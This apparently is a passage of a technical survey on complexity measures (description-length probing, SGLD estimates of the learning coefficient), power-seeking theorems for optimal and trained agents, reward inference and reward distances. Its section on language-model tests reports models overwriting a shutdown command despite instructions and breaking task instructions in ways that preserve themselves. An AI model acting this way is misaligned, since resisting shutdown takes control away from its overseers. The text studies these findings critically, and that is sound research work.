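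To estimate $L(p)$, Marty and colleagues trained a separate network on data in which only one feature was informative, and applied the prequential subtraction. This measures how quickly a network learns that feature alone, so the result shows that this speed predicts which feature a network will use when it has a choice. This is useful even if the estimates are far from the true complexities. The networks had only two hidden layers, and the theory assumes that each rule uses a separate set of features.

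### Comparisons under different codes

Researchers often want to know only which of two things is simpler. An early example is *description-length probing*, which Voita and Titov (2020) introduced in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. High accuracy doesn't prove that the activations represent the property, since the probe may have memorised the answers. In the lowest layer of the language model ELMo, probes reached 93.7 per cent accuracy on parts of speech and 96.3 per cent on tags assigned to each word at random.

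Voita and Titov instead measured the code length of the labels given the activations. The code was much shorter for the real parts of speech than for the random tags. They used both a variational and a prequential code and concluded that the two agree, which is true for most of their comparisons but not for some of the close ones. The table gives code lengths in thousands of bits, and a shorter code means the property is easier to read from the activations.

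| Comparison | Variational code | Prequential code | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech or random tags, lowest layer | 163 or 267 | 173 or 302 | Yes |
| Parts of speech or random tags, layer 1 | 85 or 470 | 96 or 515 | Yes |
| Phrase types, layer 1: trained or random network | 603 or 877 | 570 or 1,081 | Yes |
| Names of entities: layer 1 or layer 2 | 27 or 30 | 27 or 26 | No |
| Relations between nouns: layer 1 or layer 2 | 8.0 or 8.4 | 8.8 or 8.6 | No |
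| Coreference, layer 2: trained or random network | 56.8 or 54.3 | 55 or 65 | No |

In the last row, the variational code makes a network with random weights look slightly better than a trained one at showing which words refer to the same thing. Switching codes shortened one description by about 2,000 bits and lengthened the other by about 11,000, more than enough to reverse a gap of 2,500. For Kolmogorov complexity, the constant $C$ limits how much the description length can change when the machine changes. These two codes have no such constant, so the only way to check whether they give the same ranking is to compute it with both.

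Even a large difference in code length does not guarantee that the model with the shorter code is simpler, because a code that works on a different principle can reverse the order. Qiu and colleagues compared language models of different sizes when each had reached the same loss. As the number of parameters grew a hundredfold, the requential code became shorter, whereas a code with a fixed number of bits per parameter would have become a hundred times longer. Both code lengths are upper bounds on description length, so neither proves which model is simpler. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the larger models' advantage to the extra computation used to encode and decode them, and suggest that a large model could help compress the smaller ones further.

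## The learning coefficient estimated by sampling around trained weights

If a network works just as well after its weights are coarsely rounded, the weights take fewer bits to write down. The *learning coefficient*, which Sumio Watanabe introduced in 2001, measures how much room the weights have to vary as the tolerance for error becomes very small. It is central to his *singular learning theory*, a theory of models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function.

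Let $w^*$ be weights at a minimum of the loss, averaged over all the data the network might meet. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than $\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\big)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, $c$ is a constant, and the whole number $m$ is 1 in simple cases. In those cases, halving a small tolerance divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so specifying the weights takes about $\lambda$ more bits.

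With a single weight and a loss of $w^2$, the loss is below $\varepsilon$ when $|w| < \varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $V = 2\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, then $V = 2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. When $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the interval of weights with loss below $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 wide for $w^2$ and 0.2 wide for $w^4$.

The second derivative can't replace this calculation. It is five times larger for $5w^2$ than for $w^2$, but both have $\lambda = 1/2$, because curvature affects only the constant $c$. At the minimum, the second derivative is zero for $w^4$, where $\lambda = 1/4$, for $w^6$, where $\lambda = 1/6$, and for a weight that the network ignores, where $\lambda = 0$.

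If the loss curves upwards in every direction, a network with $d$ weights has a learning coefficient of $\lambda = d/2$. Real networks have lower values because some changes to the weights cancel out. For example, the loss $(u+v)^2$ has two weights but $\lambda = 1/2$, since raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged.

A low coefficient doesn't imply that a short program could compute the same function. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) describe a model with one weight that computes $w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8) f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ returns its input and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The coefficient is 1/2 at $w = 1$, where the model computes the simple function, and 1/16 at $w = 0$, where it computes the table. They admit that the example is contrived and suspect that the coefficient and program length are more closely related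 in real networks.

### The link to code length

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove that the coefficient does determine the length of one particular two-part code. Let $R_n$ be the number of extra bits this code needs for $n$ examples, compared with a code based on the true distribution of the data. Then

$$R_n = \lambda \log_2 n - (m-1)\log_2\log_2 n + O_p(1),$$

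where the last term stays bounded, with high probability, as $n$ grows. With a million examples, each unit of $\lambda$ costs about 20 bits.

The theorem assumes that the examples are independent, that each has finitely many possible values, and that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly (the data are *realisable*). Language satisfies the last condition only approximately at best, and Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for applications to language. The theorem also does not give the size of the bounded term, which could exceed the others at any realistic $n$. Its $\lambda$ is the smallest coefficient among all the best settings of the weights, whereas researchers want the *local* coefficient at the weights where training stopped.

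### Noisy steps around the trained weights

The only known general method for computing $\lambda$ exactly comes from algebraic geometry and is intractable for most networks. Lau and colleagues therefore estimate the local coefficient by sampling:

1. Start at the trained weights $w^*$ and record their loss, $L(w^*)$.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss on a small random batch of data, and update the weights by

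$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big[\,n\beta\, g + \gamma\,(w - w^*)\Big] + \text{noise},$$

   where the noise in each weight is Gaussian with variance $\eta$.

3. Repeat this many times, discard the early steps, and average the loss over the rest.
4. Subtract $L(w^*)$ and multiply by $n\beta$.

The gradient moves the weights towards lower loss, the noise moves them randomly, and the $\gamma$ term pulls them back towards $w^*$. Here $\eta$ is the step size, $n\beta$ is the inverse temperature and $\gamma$ is the localisation strength. The procedure in step 2 is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). With small enough steps and a long enough run, it should visit each $w$ with a probability proportional to $\exp\big(-n\beta L(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\big)$.

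Two examples without the localisation show why the last step works. With $t = n\beta$, the average loss is $1/(2t)$ if the loss is $w^2$ and $1/(4t)$ if it is $w^4$. Multiplying by $t$ gives the two learning coefficients, 1/2 and 1/4.

In practice, this estimator gives a proxy for $\lambda$. Watanabe proved that an ideal version is right on average as $n$ grows, but his theorem requires exact sampling within a bounded neighbourhood, with $\beta$ proportional to $1/\log n$. Lau and colleagues replaced the boundary with the pull towards $w^*$ and only conjecture that this leaves the coefficient unchanged. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that existing proofs that SGLD converges assume limits on how fast gradients grow, and that these limits fail even for simple networks with two linear layers.

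### How the settings bias the estimate

For a loss that is exactly quadratic, the effect of temperature and localisation has a simple formula, which Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) give in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. If the curvatures in the various directions are $\mu_1, \mu_2, \dots$, then exact sampling gives

$$\hat\lambda = \frac12 \sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i + \gamma/(n\beta)}.$$

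A direction adds nearly 1/2 to the estimate if its curvature is far above $\gamma/(n\beta)$, and almost nothing if its curvature is far below. Strong localisation or a low inverse temperature therefore makes the estimate too low. The table shows results for two published combinations of settings on losses with one weight. Hitchcock and Hoogland used the weakly localised combination on linear networks, and Urdshals and colleagues used the strongly localised one on language models.

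| Loss | True coefficient | $n\beta \approx 72{,}000$, $\gamma = 1$ | $n\beta = 30$, $\gamma = 300$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1000w^2$ | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.498 |
| $w^2$ | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.083 |
| $w^4$ | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.001 |

These numbers show that accurate results with one combination are little evidence of the other's accuracy. They don't measure the error in either study, because real losses have different scales. For a related measure on the language model Gemma 2 9B, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses another combination, 300 and 50,000.

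Temperature also sets how far from the minimum the sampler moves. The loss $w^4 + 0.001w^2$ has a coefficient of 1/2, because $w^2$ dominates very close to zero. Without localisation, the estimate is 0.255 at $n\beta = 1{,}000$ and reaches 0.50 only when $n\beta$ is very large. An estimate can also be too high if a weight can change without raising the loss much near the minimum but not farther out.

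The step size also biases the estimate. For the loss $w^2$ without localisation, the estimate settles at $1/(2 - \eta t)$ instead of 1/2, so it is twice the true value at $\eta t = 1$ and diverges at $\eta t = 2$. Very small steps avoid this, but the weights may then hardly move during the run, giving an estimate near zero. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) varied the settings on a single trained model and found that the estimate changed steadily with the logarithm of $\gamma$.

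The trained weights may not be at a minimum. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the case of a loss with a constant slope $s$ and no curvature. The estimate is then $-(n\beta)^2 s^2/\gamma$, although the learning coefficient can't be negative. Cai's alternative uses the variance of the loss, which doesn't require $L(w^*)$, but in this case it gives the same number with a positive sign, so the error may be harder to notice.

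### Tests on deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in sequence, with no non-linear steps between them. It is equivalent to a single matrix, the product of the others. Many combinations of matrices have the same product, so the loss has many flat directions. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the smallest learning coefficient of such a network, so these networks are the main source of ground truth for checking estimates.

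Lau and colleagues found that their estimates matched the formula closely for networks with up to 100 million weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that this test was flawed because the weights were random, so the smallest coefficient was only a lower bound on the true one. They instead constructed weights whose exact coefficient they could calculate. Some were at the most degenerate points, where the coefficient is smallest, in networks with up to 100 million weights. Others were at more typical points, where the calculation is so demanding that they had to stop at networks with about 10,000 weights.

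In a comparison of SGLD with four other samplers, every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but finding that step size required knowing the true learning coefficient. With plain SGLD, many runs also broke down numerically at the step sizes that were accurate on average. Two variants that adapt the step size to each weight, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, were accurate over a wider range in the larger networks. RMSPropSGLD's failures are also easier to detect. When its steps are too large, its estimates far exceed $d/2$, the largest possible value, whereas SGLD can return a plausible but wrong estimate.

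In the small networks, SGLD underestimated the learning coefficient at the most degenerate points but was accurate at typical ones. The two adaptive variants overestimated it at typical points, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this.

The benchmark also leaves out losses like $w^4$, the kind of case that motivates the theory. In a deep linear network, the coefficient is always half the number of directions in which the weights are constrained. The loss $w^4$ constrains one direction, but its coefficient is 1/4 rather than 1/2. A sampler could therefore pass every test on linear networks and still estimate the coefficient badly for such losses.

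Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested smaller models. For linear networks with a narrow middle layer, the estimates followed the expected curve but were more than 10 per cent too low. For polynomials fitted to inputs between −1 and 1 or in a narrower range, the estimates fell below half the degree, which is roughly the theoretical value. Lakkapragada suggests that different coefficients can give the same function on a limited range of inputs, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval. A more likely cause is that high powers barely affect the output (at $x = 0.5$, $x^{20}$ is less than one millionth), so the loss has too little curvature in those directions for the sampler to detect.

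### Compressibility in the Pythia models

Nobody knows the true coefficient of a large language model, so Urdshals and colleagues compared the estimate with a second proxy for complexity, how much compression a model can withstand. They used published checkpoints from throughout the training of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Their main method was quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. For each checkpoint, they chose the range of values that kept the loss lowest and looked for the smallest number of levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. A model that needs more levels is less compressible.

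Within each model, checkpoints with higher estimates needed more levels. Straight lines fitted this relation very well, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit), but only over part of training. The researchers left the other checkpoints out of the fits, and excluded everything after step 90,000 because training seemed to have become unstable. Other kinds of compression and disturbance gave less tidy results:

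- When they set the range by the largest weight instead of optimising it, the relation was still increasing but less linear.
- When they replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, compressibility mostly fell as the estimate rose, but it levelled off late in training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model.
- Noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected pattern, while noise of a fixed size did not, probably because the weights themselves grow or shrink during training.
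- Removing attention heads gave curves too irregular to compare with the estimates.

Urdshals and colleagues expected a linear relation because, by a less formal argument than their theorem, the bits needed per weight should be about $\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac1\varepsilon$. This formula can't explain the size of the effect. Their estimates of $\lambda$ are in the hundreds, so for a model with a billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5, it gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight. It leaves out the volume law's constant $c$, which depends on curvature and probably matters far more at this tolerance. A loss increase of 0.5 is also far from the limit that defines $\lambda$, since it reduces the typical probability of the correct next token by 39 per cent.

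### Agreement without a known answer

The agreement is evidence that the sampler's output isn't just noise, but much weaker evidence that the output is close to $\lambda$. Both methods perturb the weights by a finite amount and measure how much the loss rises, so both would respond to curvature even if neither accurately estimated the coefficient.

Training time could also explain the correlation between the estimate and compressibility. In all but the smallest Pythia models, the estimate rises smoothly during training, and plots of compressibility against training step look much like plots against the estimate. Any other quantity that rises steadily would also correlate with compressibility. Ji and colleagues found a similar problem in Pythia-1B when they compared the total curvature of each component with the effect of removing it. Across checkpoints, the median correlation was 0.59, but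 it fell to 0.15 after they adjusted for training step, loss and the scale of the weights.

Lau and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing image networks trained in different ways. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates and better test accuracy, even when the training loss had reached zero. This suggests the estimate is useful for comparing networks, however far it is from the true coefficient.

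Most researchers in this field rely on such comparisons and keep the sampler's settings fixed. Hitchcock and Hoogland's results partly support this practice. For the two adaptive samplers, the estimates began to rank networks correctly at smaller step sizes than accurate values required. But that test compared only points of the most degenerate kind, and the errors differ between kinds of point.

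Fixed settings don't guarantee a correct ranking even with perfect sampling. Suppose network A has 10 constrained directions with curvature 1,000, and network B has 100 with curvature 0.1. Their true coefficients are 5 and 50. With the Pythia settings, $\gamma/(n\beta) = 10$, and the formula for quadratic losses gives 4.95 for A and 0.50 for B. A researcher would conclude that A is ten times as complex as B, when B is actually ten times as complex as A.

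Repeating the estimates at several temperatures can reveal a reversal like this. Here, the order changes once $n\beta$ is high enough for B's shallow directions to count. In a real language model, the count may not settle at any temperature. Ji and colleagues found that samplers with standard settings moved the weights of Pythia-1B by several times their typical size, which changed the model's predictions. When they restricted sampling to the region where predictions stay the same, the estimate for each component depended almost entirely on curvature, and the curvatures ranged from large to small without a gap. Raising the inverse temperature a hundredfold therefore increased the estimates about fifteenfold, with no sign of levelling off.

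## Optimal policies and the trained policies that stand for them

Many arguments about advanced AI start from the optimal policy, the behaviour that would earn the most reward, and assume that better training brings a system closer to it. For most tasks, nobody can compute this policy. Researchers use trained systems to estimate how well it could perform, and they use theorems about it to predict what trained systems will do.

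The usual setting is a *Markov decision process*. An agent in some state picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *return* is the expected total reward, where a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less:

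$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

An *optimal policy* $\pi^*$ has the highest possible return, and the *policy regret* of $\pi$ is $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)$.

### Computing an optimal policy

If the agent always sees the current state, a computer can find an optimal policy in time polynomial in the size of a table of all the states, actions and probabilities. But the table can be too large to use. An environment described by 100 yes-or-no facts has $2^{100}$ states, about $10^{30}$.

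Partial observation makes planning much harder, because the best action may depend on everything the agent has seen so far. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning under partial observation over a limited number of steps is *PSPACE-complete*. This puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which is enough for every problem in NP and #P. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can always decide whether some policy exceeds a given return when the number of steps is unlimited.

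With discounting, a planner can in principle approximate the optimal return as closely as desired by looking far enough ahead. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after step $T$ adds at most $\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$ to the return, so the planner can ignore it when $T$ is large enough. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, keeping this bound below 1 requires planning 459 steps ahead.

### Regret against the best trained policy

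For large tasks, researchers often replace $\pi^*$ with the best policy anyone has trained. Its return is a lower bound on the optimal return, so regret measured against it is too low. Suppose the optimal return is 100, the best trained policy gets 80 and the policy under study gets 70. The measured regret is 10, and the true regret is 30.

The error is the same for every policy on a given task, so their ranking is correct. The error varies between tasks, and unequal errors can reverse a ranking, as they did with the circuits found by greedy search.

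Solving an easier version of the task sometimes gives an upper bound on the optimal return. For example, an agent that sees the whole state can do at least as well as one that sees only part of it, so if the fully observed version is small enough to solve, its optimal return is an upper bound. The bound may be far too high if the main difficulty of the original task is inferring the hidden part of the state.

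### Optimal policies tend to keep options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions, and they prove a result about optimal policies without computing any.

In the smallest case, an agent has two actions. One leads to outcome A, and the other leads to a fork where the agent can choose between B and C. The agent then stays in its chosen outcome permanently and cares only about the reward there. If the three rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so going to the fork is optimal with probability 2/3. If A represents being switched off, staying on is optimal for most random rewards.

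Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to earn reward from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big],$$

where $V^*_R(s)$ is the optimal return from state $s$ under the reward $R$. For rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the power of A is 1/2, the mean of one draw. The power of the fork is 2/3, the mean of the larger of two draws.

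In the theorem, "most" refers to a count of the permutations of a reward function, so the rewards don't need to be random. For example, the rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. Going to the fork is optimal in four of these and going to A in two. More generally, the theorem covers two actions that lead to separate regions, where the futures available after the first include a relabelled copy of those available after the second. For any reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the first action as favour the second.

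The proof covers optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice. They also say they don't yet understand when seeking power in this sense takes power from anyone else.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the requirement that the agent be optimal. They consider any decision procedure with adjustable parameters, such as the reward used in training. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if permuting the parameters turns every choice of the first set into a choice of the second. If $n$ permutations do this and no two of them ever produce the same parameters, at least $n$ times as many parameter settings lead to the second set as to the first. In the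 smallest case, swapping A's reward with B's or with C's gives $n = 2$, and therefore the same two-to-one ratio.

The result is general enough to hold for agents that nobody would describe as seeking power. An agent that picks the *worst* outcome under its reward also goes to the fork in four of the six cases, and an agent that picks an outcome at random goes there two times in three. The ratio is the same because it comes from the number of outcomes.

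Whether a training method is retargetable depends on how capable it is. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN doesn't leave the first room under any of the rewards that Turner and Tadepalli consider, so changing the reward can't send it elsewhere. Changing the reward probably can redirect Go-Explore, which explores far better. Turner and Tadepalli therefore speculate that better training methods will produce more power-seeking. They also note that a reward changes a network during training without necessarily becoming its goal.

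Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to allow for this. They consider every goal under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. Training leaves the value of unvisited states open, so permuting the rewards of those states gives another goal that fits. Now suppose that the agent reaches an unfamiliar state where it can either shut down or carry on:

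1. Take any goal that fits the training and makes shutting down optimal.
2. Swap the reward for shutting down with the reward of a new state that the agent can visit again and again.
3. Under the swapped goal, carrying on is better, because it earns the higher reward repeatedly.

If there are $n$ such states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals favour carrying on. With nine states, that is 90 per cent.

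To turn this share into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal at random from all those that fit. They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that rewards are never negative, that $\gamma$ is high, and that the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. They list these as simplifications for later work to relax.

### Objections to counting goals

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent maximises its own values, not permutations of them. To learn about a real agent from the count, we need to know how likely training is to produce each permutation. Suppose training makes each of the two assignments that favour A four times as likely as each of the four that favour the fork. The agent then goes to A with probability 8/12, which reverses the original odds. Designers do try to choose rewards that lead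 to good results, though Turner and colleagues warn that this may be hard.

The count also depends on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep for ever but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rewards favour going there. In the smallest case, splitting A into three variants with independent rewards raises the probability that A's side is optimal from 1/3 to 3/5. Thorstad has some sympathy with the reply that a sensible agent would value the variants almost equally, but this reply abandons the equal treatment of permutations on which the theorem depends. The 2/3 and the 90 per cent are therefore proxies for the probability that a trained agent avoids shutdown, with no known bound on their error.

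Even an agent that likes to keep its options open may not want to disempower humanity, just as most people want money but wouldn't rob a bank. Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that capable systems will understand what people want. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. This shows how a model answers questions, but is much weaker evidence of how a more capable agent would act. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a middle position. It argues that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that the claim is likely to predict behaviour better where agents have a chance of near-absolute power.

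### Tests on language models

If reinforcement learning favours power-seeking, more reinforcement learning should produce more power-seeking. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on 16 checkpoints of the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think. They used 76 prompts on topics such as evading shutdown and hiding unwanted behaviour, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

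| Stage of training | Answers judged power-seeking or similar |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The peak is doubtful because a second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of the answers at step 200, compared with 88 per cent at the end. The researchers also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, which could have hidden some of the behaviour if later checkpoints reasoned for longer. Still, the decline is evidence that the behaviour doesn't rise steadily with training in this model. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model was only writing about shutdown and had no options to gain or lose.

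*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller and Dung, 2026) tested ten models on realistic, low-stakes tasks in a computer terminal, using a program to check the state of the computer afterwards. Across 1,680 runs, most models broke instructions in ways that would serve many goals, such as preserving themselves, but only rarely. Two Gemini models accounted for 66 per cent of the cases, and three tasks for 85 per cent. If the options in the environment largely determined this behaviour, one would expect it to be spread more evenly across the models.

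According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), researchers running such experiments often treat refusal to shut down as a proxy for power-seeking. In one experiment it describes, models were told to shut down partway through a series of maths problems, and sometimes overwrote the shutdown command even when explicitly instructed not to. This disobedience is worrying, but it need not be power-seeking, since a model whose only goal was to finish the problems would do the same.

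### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's behaviour and infers the reward they are pursuing. To do so, it has to assume some relation between the two. The simplest assumption is that the person acts optimally, but this leaves a lot open. Someone who always picks A gives no clue whether they prefer B to C. A common alternative, *Boltzmann rationality*, assumes that the person is noisily optimal:

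$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)},$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best return available after action $a$ in state $s$, and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. If this is exactly right, enough data reveal how the person would rank all policies.

Nobody behaves exactly like this, so Skalse and Abate (2024) work out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* how far a wrong assumption can distort the inferred reward. A wrong value of $\beta$ is harmless because it only rescales the reward. But they prove that arbitrarily small errors of three other kinds can make the inferred reward very different from the true one.

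A small error in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. If two options differ in value by 0.02 and $\beta = 1$, the person picks the better one 50.5 per cent of the time. If the observed rate is 49.5 per cent, the algorithm infers the opposite preference. Even with 10,000 observed choices, the standard error is half a percentage point.

An error in the discount factor can do as much damage. If the algorithm assumes that $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 90 points for entering a certain room and a penalty of 100 for leaving it one step later have a net value of $90 - 0.9 \times 100 = 0$, so the algorithm can't determine whether the person's reward includes these two terms. If the person's discount factor is actually 0.91, the terms are worth $90 - 91 = -1$. If both terms are multiplied by a million, avoiding the room matters more to the person than anything else.

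The same can happen if the algorithm's model of the environment is slightly wrong. A bet that gains 100 points for heads and loses 100 for tails is worth nothing on average if the coin is fair. If the coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, the bet is worth 2 points on average, and again one can multiply the stakes by a million.

These results concern the worst reward that fits the behaviour. An algorithm biased towards small rewards wouldn't add millions of points for entering a room, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may help. But the restriction must not exclude the true reward, and there is no simple way to ensure that.

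### Distances between rewards

Suppose a developer has a learned reward and, for a benchmark, the true reward. A policy change that raises the return under the learned reward may lower the true return. The *worst-case regret* is the largest such loss, as a share of the range between the highest and lowest possible true returns.

One way to test a learned reward is to train a policy on it and measure the policy's true return, but *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) points out that a bad result may be the fault of the training, and that a good result may not carry over to another environment. Suppose the true rewards for outcomes A, B and C are 10, 5 and 0, and the learned rewards are 10, 0 and 5. Both make A the best choice, so the optimal policy for the learned reward has no regret. If A becomes unavailable, the same learned reward leads to C, the worst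 outcome.

The problem appears in the worst-case regret even while A is available. A policy that picks A and B equally often has a learned return of 5 and a true return of 7.5. Always picking C gives the same learned return but a true return of 0, so the worst-case regret is 75 per cent of the range.

Searching all pairs of policies like this is impractical in a large environment, so researchers compute a distance between the two rewards instead. Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC, takes three steps:

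1. Adjust both rewards to remove terms that cancel over time, like the 90 and 100 points for the room.
2. Compute the correlation $\rho$ between the adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions from one state to the next.
3. Return $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for exact opposites.

With only one choice to make, the adjustment amounts to subtracting the mean. This gives (5, 0, −5) and (5, −5, 0), which have a correlation of 0.5 and a distance of 0.5.

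Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of the optimal policy for the learned reward is at most

$$\frac{16K}{1-\gamma}\,\lVert R \rVert_2\, D_{\text{EPIC}},$$

where $\lVert R \rVert_2$ is the size of the true reward and $K$ is lower if the chosen distribution covers the transitions that optimal policies make. The bound can be very loose. With 32 states, four actions, a uniform distribution and $\gamma = 0.95$, $K$ can be as high as 4,096 and the fraction as high as 1.3 million. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, add that $\lVert R \rVert_2$ can be huge even when all policies have nearly the same return, so EPIC gives no upper bound on worst-case regret as a share of the range. It gives no lower bound either, because two rewards can rank all policies identically and still have a positive EPIC distance.

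Their own distances, called STARC metrics, also remove terms that cancel on average across the possible next states, like the points for heads and tails. This requires knowing the environment's probabilities or sampling from them. For any STARC metric $d$, they prove that there are positive constants $L$ and $U$ such that

$$L\,d \le \text{worst-case regret} \le U\,d.$$

A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. When the distance is not zero, its usefulness depends on how far apart $L$ and $U$ are in the given environment. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC metric had a correlation of 0.86 with the regret of optimal policies, and EPIC had a correlation of 0.78.

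In larger environments, even the distance has to be estimated. Skalse and colleagues tested an estimator on a simulated robot arm, where distances could range from 0 to 2. The estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for an equivalent reward, whose exact distance is 0, and 1.71 for the opposite reward. They suspect that random errors always increase the estimate. The estimator ranked all four rewards in the test correctly, but a developer who saw only the 0.90 might have rejected a reward equivalent to the true one.

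### Low error with high regret

Outside benchmarks, nobody has the true reward to compare with, so developers check a learned reward's average error on a sample of human judgements. Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that a low enough average error guarantees low regret. However, for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions for which optimising the learned reward can still lead to high regret.

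Suppose a policy chooses among many answers, and the learned reward is correct for all but one of them. That answer has a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 1, while the best answer has 0.9 under both. If the bad answer makes up one millionth of the data, the learned reward's average error is 0.000001. Yet the optimal policy for the learned reward always gives the bad answer, so its regret is 0.9, the largest possible.

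In general, the regret is at most the error on the answer the policy picks plus the error on the best answer. If every answer makes up at least a fraction $p$ of the data, an average error of $\varepsilon$ limits the sum of these two errors to $\varepsilon/p$. If no answer is rarer than one in a million, guaranteeing a regret below 0.01 therefore requires an average error below $10^{-8}$. Most answers a language model could give are far rarer than that.

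A trained policy may never find the bad answer, in which case its regret is lower than that of the optimal policy for the learned reward. With more training, the policy may find that answer, which is one way a system over-optimises a learned reward. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the policy close to a starting model, but Fluri and colleagues show that even with this penalty, a learned reward with low error can produce a policy with high regret.

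## The best policy under a penalty for leaving the starting model

For language models, the usual penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model. The optimal policy under this penalty has an exact formula. It gives some probability to every response the starting model could produce, whereas an optimal policy without a penalty produces only responses with the highest reward.

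Fix a prompt, and let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives the response $y$, and $r(y)$ the reward. Training tries to maximise

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\Big],$$

where the coefficient $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. The optimum reweights the starting model by the exponential of the reward:

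$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the formula for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi_\beta$. Any other policy falls short of the optimum by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$.

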